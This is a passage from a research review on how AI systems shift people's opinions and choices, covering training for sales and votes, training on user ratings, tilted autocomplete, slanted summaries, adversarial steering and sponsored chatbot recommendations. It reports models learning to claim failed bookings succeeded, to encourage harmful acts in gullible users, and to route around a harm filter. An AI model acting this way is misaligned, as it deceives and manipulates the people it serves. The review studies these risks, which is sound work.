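| Campaign speeches | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with unsupported figures nearly tripled. In one example, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. El and Zou call such figures disinformation, but the judge flagged any number missing from the source, so a correct figure from another source would also count. Llama's posts improved on the same measure while winning more contests, so competition doesn't always make a model less truthful.

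The evidence on sales is weak. The abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54% both before and after training. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

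Charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken" also became more common in the speeches, appearing in 29.9% of Qwen's, up from 26.7%. El and Zou count this populist language as a harm, but it is a change of tone that need not involve a false claim.

The results depended partly on who was in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience of characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive pitches and populist language again rose on average, but unsupported figures in speeches did not, and posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less often than before training. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages would also help separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of the extra training.

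The model may have invented details because it was not penalized for doing so. The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches when they chose, so they could not check the claims. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description named no material. El and Zou point out that real customers know things about the world and may punish inventions, which could weaken the effect.

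In a test of one result on people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with the simulated shoppers. The very small reported p-value overstates the certainty because its calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24. The test suggests that pitches that win over simulated shoppers can also appeal to real ones. But participants only said which text would make them more likely to buy, and nobody measured whether the pitches misled them.

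### Learning to please users

Approval is a more common reward than sales, because chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been through safety training to win such ratings. All the users were simulated, most by another copy of the same model and some by GPT-4o-mini, and they rated conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both and repeated the process with the new version.

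They built four settings in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

- **Therapy.** Users want to do something harmful, such as drink or gamble, and like being encouraged.
- **Booking.** The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see that.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and enjoy it if they do.
- **Politics.** Users ask questions that reveal their own opinion and like to hear it confirmed.

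Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in every setting. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks whether it would be stealing to take medicine from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to keep colleagues from noticing. In the booking setting, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of the risky option, which made users more likely to choose it.

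Not every real user would reward bad advice, so the researchers next made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

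The cue could be unrelated to gullibility. In one variant, half of the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat fans of red and fans of blue differently. In another, the opening message did not distinguish the two groups, so the model could tell them apart only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

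To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini screen the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. In the booking setting, the filter recognised lies about bookings and stopped the model from learning to tell them, but the model was still rewarded for avoiding an error message. It learned a subtler tactic instead, talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. That question makes no false claim, and a user who had asked only for a ticket would have little reason to suspect that the tool had failed.

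Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as before training on public tests for flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such users but not how many real users resemble them. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the 2% result makes this matter less, since a model could learn the behaviour from a small minority of such users. This is reasonable, but the model would also need a usable cue for recognising those users and enough ratings from them to learn from. They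 did not run the experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human approval can lead models to mislead the people who rate their answers to factual and coding questions.

Testing a finished model on people is easier than training one on their reactions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports such tests with participants in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Measuring those changes requires human participants, though simulations can help measure the use of tactics.

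### Rewarding a change of opinion

A developer could also reward a model directly for changing people's opinions, instead of for clicks or ratings. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments that did this with real people. The experiments concern overt persuasion, but they are the best evidence on what a model learns when it is rewarded for changing beliefs.

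In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

The team used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change the other person's opinion. They used this model to choose the chatbot's replies rather than to train the chatbot. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The team also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

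Training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, but the average gains were smaller. Two open models moved opinion by 7.3 points, and using the reward model to choose among their candidate replies added 2.3 points, or about a third. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it added only 0.6 points to 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain, since imitation also copies the many sentences that did nothing to persuade.

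The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models information about the participant added less than half a point.

To see why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also made the AI more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. They conclude that dense information is a key driver of AI persuasion.

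The evidence for this is strong but indirect, because an instruction to use facts may also change the tone or structure of an argument. The reward model's results suggest that the number of claims isn't the only thing that matters. For the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The rest may come from better-chosen claims or from unmeasured qualities.

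### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A web-searching model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate was 62% with instructions to use facts and 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced accuracy in the open models by about two percentage points.

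The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. The errors more likely arise because a model that has to supply 25 facts runs out of ones it can state accurately. If so, a developer might be able to remove the errors and keep much of the persuasive effect, but a reward for persuasion alone gives no reason to do so.

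The inaccurate claims in this study were made to real people, unlike those in *Moloch's Bargain*. Participants could have objected to false claims or looked them up, but an average of 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training were still inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. Those combinations moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points.

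### Do emotional appeals do most of the work?

In the *Science* results, chatbots persuaded people more by presenting facts than by telling stories. Presenting facts also worked better than moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. At least for open argument by chatbots, these results count against many people's expectation that a manipulative machine would work on feelings, and against some theories of politics, which hold that facts rarely move partisans.

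None of the instructions asked for emotion as such, though, and a story can contain facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that these strategies may be weaker only when a machine uses them, for example because people think a chatbot has less empathy. A human canvasser who describes a sick relative usually has one, while a chatbot has no relatives. The participants were also paid, and people scrolling through a feed would give an argument less attention.

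Emotion seems to have a better record of winning attention than of changing opinions. Sad words, for example, raised click rates on Upworthy. The most effective tactic therefore depends on the reward. A model trained on clicks may learn to use sadness, one trained on approval may learn to flatter, and one trained on changes of opinion may learn to present many facts.

It is less clear which technique matters most for subtle influence. A suggested phrase or a two-line summary has no room for 25 claims, so wording and emphasis may count for more there than in a nine-minute debate. But a longer summary can influence readers through its choice of facts, without arguing. It could give five facts for one side of a question and two for the other, all true and calmly worded, and a filter for lies or emotional language would remove none of them.

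## Do tilted writing suggestions and summaries change people's opinions?

A summary that gives five facts for one side and two for the other matters only if it moves readers' opinions toward the favored side. Researchers have tested this kind of tilt by giving people an AI tool for some other purpose, such as writing a post or looking up an event, then asking for their opinions.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

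Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of *latent persuasion* in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They reasoned that a writing tool could make some opinions easier to express, just as a nudge makes some choices easier to make. People would then write those opinions more often, perhaps come to hold them, and pass them on to readers. This could happen without anyone writing a persuasive message or intending the tool to favor an opinion.

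The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an autocomplete tool running on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation in grey text about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key. For one group, a hidden instruction made the tool argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. In early trials the model drifted towards whatever the writer was arguing, so to keep the tilt strong, the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In the experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that the tool suggested argued the intended side.

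Participants who used a tilted assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in their posts for the view the assistant promoted. Their opinions also moved, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant favourable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. On the whole answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD the other way. Having an assistant can't alone explain this, because the two groups with assistants moved in opposite directions.

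Haste played some part in the effect on the posts, since paid participants could accept suggestions just to finish sooner. But they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the tool and accepted only 11.5% whole. The effect was nearly twice as large among people who finished within 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes, though it was still clear in the slower group.

### Shifts among people who accepted nothing

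In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise the study's purpose.

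People who used the tilted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. If their answers varied about as much as those in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, that difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to accept nothing rather than being randomly assigned to, so comparing them with unaided writers is less reliable than comparing whole groups. But this selection probably makes the shift look smaller than it was. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing should have started further from the tool's position than the average participant,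 yet they ended up closer to it than the unaided group.

In the second experiment, the team measured opinions weeks before the writing task to see how far each person's views moved. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Aided participants' opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those of the unaided group did not move.

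### Awareness and warnings

Most people who saw the tilted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had found the same, though their participants noticed the tilt more often when it opposed their own view. The suggestions were called unbalanced by 10% of participants whose view they matched and 30% of those whose view they opposed, but more than half of the second group still called them balanced.

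The 2023 experiment contains another sign that people did not notice their opinions had changed. At the end, participants recalled what they had thought of social media before they began to write. These recollections leaned towards the tool's side by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people may have believed they had held their new opinion all along.

Interviews help explain how people can move this far and still feel in charge. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote with a similar tool and then discussed a replay of their session. They could reject any sentence, but they didn't control which ideas the tool suggested. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another saw in the replay that the text had moved away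 from their original neutral position and was content with that, since they could have deleted anything they disagreed with.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues told some participants that the tool was biased before they wrote, and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The result surprised the team because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation.

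A likely difference is that a warning about misinformation prepares people to reject a false claim, whereas a tilted suggestion can be true and relevant. A warned writer still finds nothing wrong with a sentence about online harassment, and the warning does not supply the arguments the tool left out. The experiment did not test this explanation, and with 1,097 people spread over several groups, it could have missed a small benefit from warning people. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestions while people are writing to work. Bhat and colleagues propose changing the tool instead, for example by moving suggestions that could alter a writer's argument to a sidebar, or by offering several at once so that none looks like the default.

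### From writers to readers

Latent persuasion has a second stage, when other people read the assisted text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this stage with ordinary, untilted tools in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

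Readers who did not know AI was involved rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. When the researchers warned a new group of writers that AI tends to have this effect, they did not edit more often or like the AI text less.

Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed little. Röttger and colleagues attribute the extra persuasion to this distortion. But the AI also changed impressions of the writer most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the advantage may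 be larger in those cases partly because the AI-assisted paragraphs were compared with weaker ones.

The tools pushed each paragraph further in the direction its writer already favoured, so this exaggeration is not a tilt. It does show that edits can affect readers even when the writer has reviewed and approved them. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference to the exaggeration. Generating several versions and choosing the one that a trained model rated closest to the writer's position cut it by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%.

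### Accurate summaries of history

People who look something up, unlike people writing with AI suggestions, don't have a draft of their own to defend. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

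Some participants read Wikipedia summaries, and the others read one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only that it was a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data and had it write from that point of view. The AI summaries were all factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

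| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal prompt | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The model's default lean therefore moved readers half as far as a requested liberal lean did, and about as far as a requested conservative lean moved them the other way. Someone who asks a neutral question can get an answer that sways them about as much as some deliberately slanted answers would.

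The default result depends on treating Wikipedia as neutral. Wikipedia's articles on these events may be slanted themselves, and they differ from GPT-4o's text in style as well as politics. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids both problems because the same model wrote them. Readers of the two versions ended up 0.31 points apart, about 0.4 SD.

Another reason for caution about the default summaries is that they had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analysed each group separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for no effect, and found moderate support for that conclusion. The liberal version affected all three groups, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, possibly because the instruction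 went against the model's own lean and produced less convincing text.

GPT-4o's default summaries leaned liberal for many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, though the researchers tested the effect on readers for only two. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that news summaries by other AI systems tended to be less slanted than the original articles.

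Daniel Karell, a Yale sociologist who worked on the study, had thought it might well find nothing. He told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team deliberately chose obscure events. He thinks summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views about them. An experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates, fits this expectation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports that one-sided search information strongly affected opinions of the voting system, but less so among people who had come across it before.

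### Summaries that add no facts

Wikipedia and GPT-4o may have given readers different information about the Seattle strike. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They built mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Some of the 2,004 American participants saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew on the same results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

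Summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and summaries of harms made them 0.27 less favourable. The summaries contained only information already on the page, and people with a summary spent no longer reading than people without one. Summaries affected attitudes more when they were at the top of the page than in the middle, though the difference was clear only for summaries of harms.

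The effects on other answers were less consistent. Summaries of harms changed people's intentions, such as whether they planned to drink raw milk, and their support for restrictions, each by a little over 0.2 SD. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

Xu and colleagues asked for one-sided summaries, but a model can change the tone of its source without being asked to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that several older models changed the sentiment in about 22% of summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, people said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading AI summaries of reviews, compared with 52% after reading the reviews themselves.

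### Looking things up with a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied conversations with a chatbot instead of fixed text. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot to learn about little-known policies, and then to divide a city's spare funds among four services. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. In the first task, most people used it like a search engine, and about 6% asked for its opinion. In the budget task 48% did, so that task was closer to openly asking for advice.

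Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who used the liberal one gave an average of 5.0% more to education and took 6.6% from public safety. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. These are only correlations, because neither noticing nor knowledge was randomly assigned.

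The conservative chatbot did not significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative policies, probably because they already supported those policies. The liberal chatbot did not raise either party's support for liberal policies more than the neutral one did. However, the neutral chatbot moved both parties in the liberal direction, so it may not have been a neutral control.

Fisher and colleagues also describe earlier evidence on autocomplete as mixed. They contrast the result of Jakesch and colleagues with a 2023 study by Wambsganss and colleagues that found no influence. The experiments with clear effects mostly used strong tilts and topics on which many people have no firm opinion. A weaker tilt or a more familiar topic could easily have no measurable effect.

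### What causes the shift?

A tilted tool could change opinions by supplying facts, by making some facts stand out, by leading people to adopt the views they have written, or by appearing neutral, so that people trust it. The experiments can distinguish between some of these explanations.

The search summaries changed people's opinions without adding new facts, so new facts aren't necessary. Autocomplete had a larger effect than a list of the AI's arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain its effect. But people saw the list only once, before they started writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they looked for something to say. The comparison therefore shows that the way arguments are delivered matters, but not whether autocomplete had more effect because people were writing with it or because they paid more attention to the arguments.

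Williams-Ceci lists three of psychologists' theories about why people come to believe what they write. People may change their opinion to match their text because a mismatch is uncomfortable (*cognitive dissonance*). They may infer their opinion from what they see themselves writing (*self-perception theory*). Or writing for one side may bring that side's arguments to mind more easily (*biased scanning*). She did not design her experiments to distinguish between these theories.

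The shift also appeared among people who accepted no suggestions, so it doesn't require the tool's sentences to end up in the text. The tool's ideas could still get there in the writer's words. Bhat and colleagues checked this in records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Excluding accepted text, participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it.

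That figure probably overstates the tool's influence, because the tool continued whatever the participant had typed. Someone who had already begun to write about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. In the safer comparison, between randomly assigned groups, people with the critical tool devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable tool devoted more to global connections and friends. Some interviewees took up a suggested topic to argue against it, which suggests that a tool can influence what people write about even when it doesn't change their position.

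The effect of framing is harder to isolate. The liberal and conservative history summaries could differ in both their choice of facts and their wording, so the Yale experiment can't separate the two effects. The search summaries show that selection can change opinions without new facts, but they also repeated one side's claims, and the repetition may have had its own effect.

Evidence conflicts on whether people who trust AI are more easily influenced by it. Xu and colleagues found that summaries often had more effect on people who trusted AI in general. But *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found that people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to one-sided information, while those who believed that machines are more objective than people (the *machine heuristic*) were more susceptible. The researchers did not vary participants' trust or beliefs about machines. A more direct test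 would show everyone the same summary and tell only half of them that an AI wrote it.

### Survey answers and settled views

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the writing or reading. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found that nearly all experiments in the field measured opinion immediately and that long follow-ups were rare. It is unknown whether the shift from a tilted autocomplete lasts for a week.

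Research on overt persuasion offers a rough guide to how long the effect of a tilted suggestion might last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people between five and ten months after their conversations with a chatbot or a human persuader. The chatbots' effect was still detectable but had shrunk substantially. The effect of a tilted suggestion might fade sooner, because people gave the suggestion less thought, or last longer, because they worked it into an argument of their own. Biased scanning would predict a short-lived effect, since arguments that come to mind easily just after someone has written them may not do so a month later.

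Repeated exposure could make up for the fading of these effects. Karell thinks that small effects may accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but his experiment did not test this. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed people's opinions.

Most of the participants came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Xu and colleagues paid $1 for a task that typically took under five minutes. Paid participants have a reason to hurry, and Jakesch and colleagues found larger effects on the posts of participants who hurried. Participants also have to write about the assigned topic or look at the assigned page, whereas people outside a study might switch the suggestions off or never write about the topic. Röttger and colleagues expect people to edit AI text more carefully when their job or reputation depends on it.

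Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. The disguised surveys make this less likely, and only about 14% of participants in the 2023 experiment suspected that the researchers might be studying the assistant's effect on opinions. A harder problem is that many people have no settled view of standardised testing or a strike in 1919. When asked, they form an answer from whatever is on their mind, which the experiment has just influenced. A shift of 0.2 SD may therefore mean that people have changed their minds a little, or they may return to their old answers within a month. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues measured opinions weeks before the task, which shows where people started, but only another survey weeks after it could show whether the shift lasted.

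## Can small changes in presentation shift choices when no argument is made?

Moods and choices may be harder to shift than opinions about an obscure strike, and researchers can often observe what people do instead of surveying them. The standard example predates chatbots and concerns which posts people saw from their friends.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feed, the page that gathers friends' posts, of 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user.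 Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their writing fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose slightly. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points amounts to one fewer positive word in five weeks of posting.

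No user would notice such a change, and an experiment with a few hundred people would be too small to detect it. This experiment had about 155,000 people in each group, so the margin of error was about 0.007 SD. The paper gives its smallest effect as 0.001 SD, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.01, so 0.001 is probably a misprint.

It is less certain that anyone's mood changed. Someone with a gloomier feed may write in a gloomier tone without feeling worse. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. But this effect and the opposite one, in which people who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words, are the weakest in the study. The researchers argue that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

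Facebook relied on the data policy that users accept when they open an account and did not ask participants for permission. Cornell University, where two of the researchers were based, decided that its ethics programme did not cover an experiment that Facebook had run for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that federal research rules did not bind a private company, but was still concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

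### Programs that search for ways to steer people

Facebook's researchers decided in advance what to hide, but a program can search for the arrangement that works best if it has something to test arrangements on. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed how to do this with simple games. In one, the player repeatedly picks one of two squares on a screen and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face.

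The researchers first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 earlier players, until it could predict a player's next pick from the picks and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, against this simulated player, because the training takes far more rounds than people could play. Before each pick, the adversary set which squares would give a reward, and it received its own reward whenever the simulated player chose a target square. Finally, the adversary played against 157 real people.

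The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither square was better overall, but people chose the target 70% of the time instead of the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. In simulations, it placed the target's rewards on turns when the player was likely to pick the target, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square. A player who had settled on the target would therefore never find out that the other square was also giving rewards.

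The adversary needed data about people to do this well. Against the simulated human player, it got the target chosen 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm.

A second game was a purer test of presentation because the adversary controlled only the order of events. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind. The adversary couldn't change the number of rare shapes, but it moved them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 players who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

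In a third game, people lent money to a partner over ten rounds. The partner was an adversary trained to maximise its own profit. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the method can also be used to make outcomes fairer. These games are very different from everyday choices. Nobody has a prior reason to prefer the left square, and in two of the games the adversary controlled the payoffs as well as their timing.

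Later work has extended the idea to AI assistants. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an assistant worked with teams of people for ten rounds, then tried to lower their scores over the next 15. When it planned its attack with a machine-learned model of human behaviour, 13 teams scored below the level projected from their first ten rounds. When it used a cognitive model instead, the drop among 12 other teams was not statistically significant. The study had few teams, and its comparison depends on the projection.

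In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues returned to the original games to find out how the steering works. They modelled the players with a much simpler network with only four internal units. They report that, in the two-squares game, the adversary significantly changed only the states that the network settles into after going unrewarded. They propose using this kind of analysis to check whether a company's reward system is covertly steering its users.

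A search for changes that fool a machine can also have a small effect on people, even if it uses no data about them. Engineers can alter a picture of an elephant so slightly that people would dismiss the change as noise, while a computer vision system mistakes the elephant for a clock. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that alterations designed to fool machines also biased human judgements (summarised in Google DeepMind, 2024). In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers put the bias at 2 to 3% for a very slight alteration and said it grew with larger ones. The alterations probably affect people because people and machines respond to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images.

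### Sponsored products in chatbots

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separated the effect of order from that of wording. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

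Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and showed its suggestions in a row with sponsored books first. The chatbot's instructions varied. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

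| Promotion of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, first in the row, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% is not clearly above the 20% baseline. The chatbot's 26.8% is clearly above the baseline, but not clearly above the search page's figure. The baseline was calculated rather than measured, because no group saw the books without promotion.

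Wording mattered far more. The chatbots told to persuade praised almost every sponsored book, much as a salesperson would, but this praise had no measurable link to what people chose, perhaps because it hardly varied. Choices were most strongly linked to how the chatbots described the other books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and still 29 words longer when the chatbot was hiding its aim. Salvi and colleagues did not randomise these tactics, so the links may partly reflect other differences between conversations. But they suggest that a chatbot can sell a product largely by making the alternatives sound less appealing, without saying anything false.

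The warning and labels did not clearly change people's choices, much as warnings failed to protect writers from biased autocomplete. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because it was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points.

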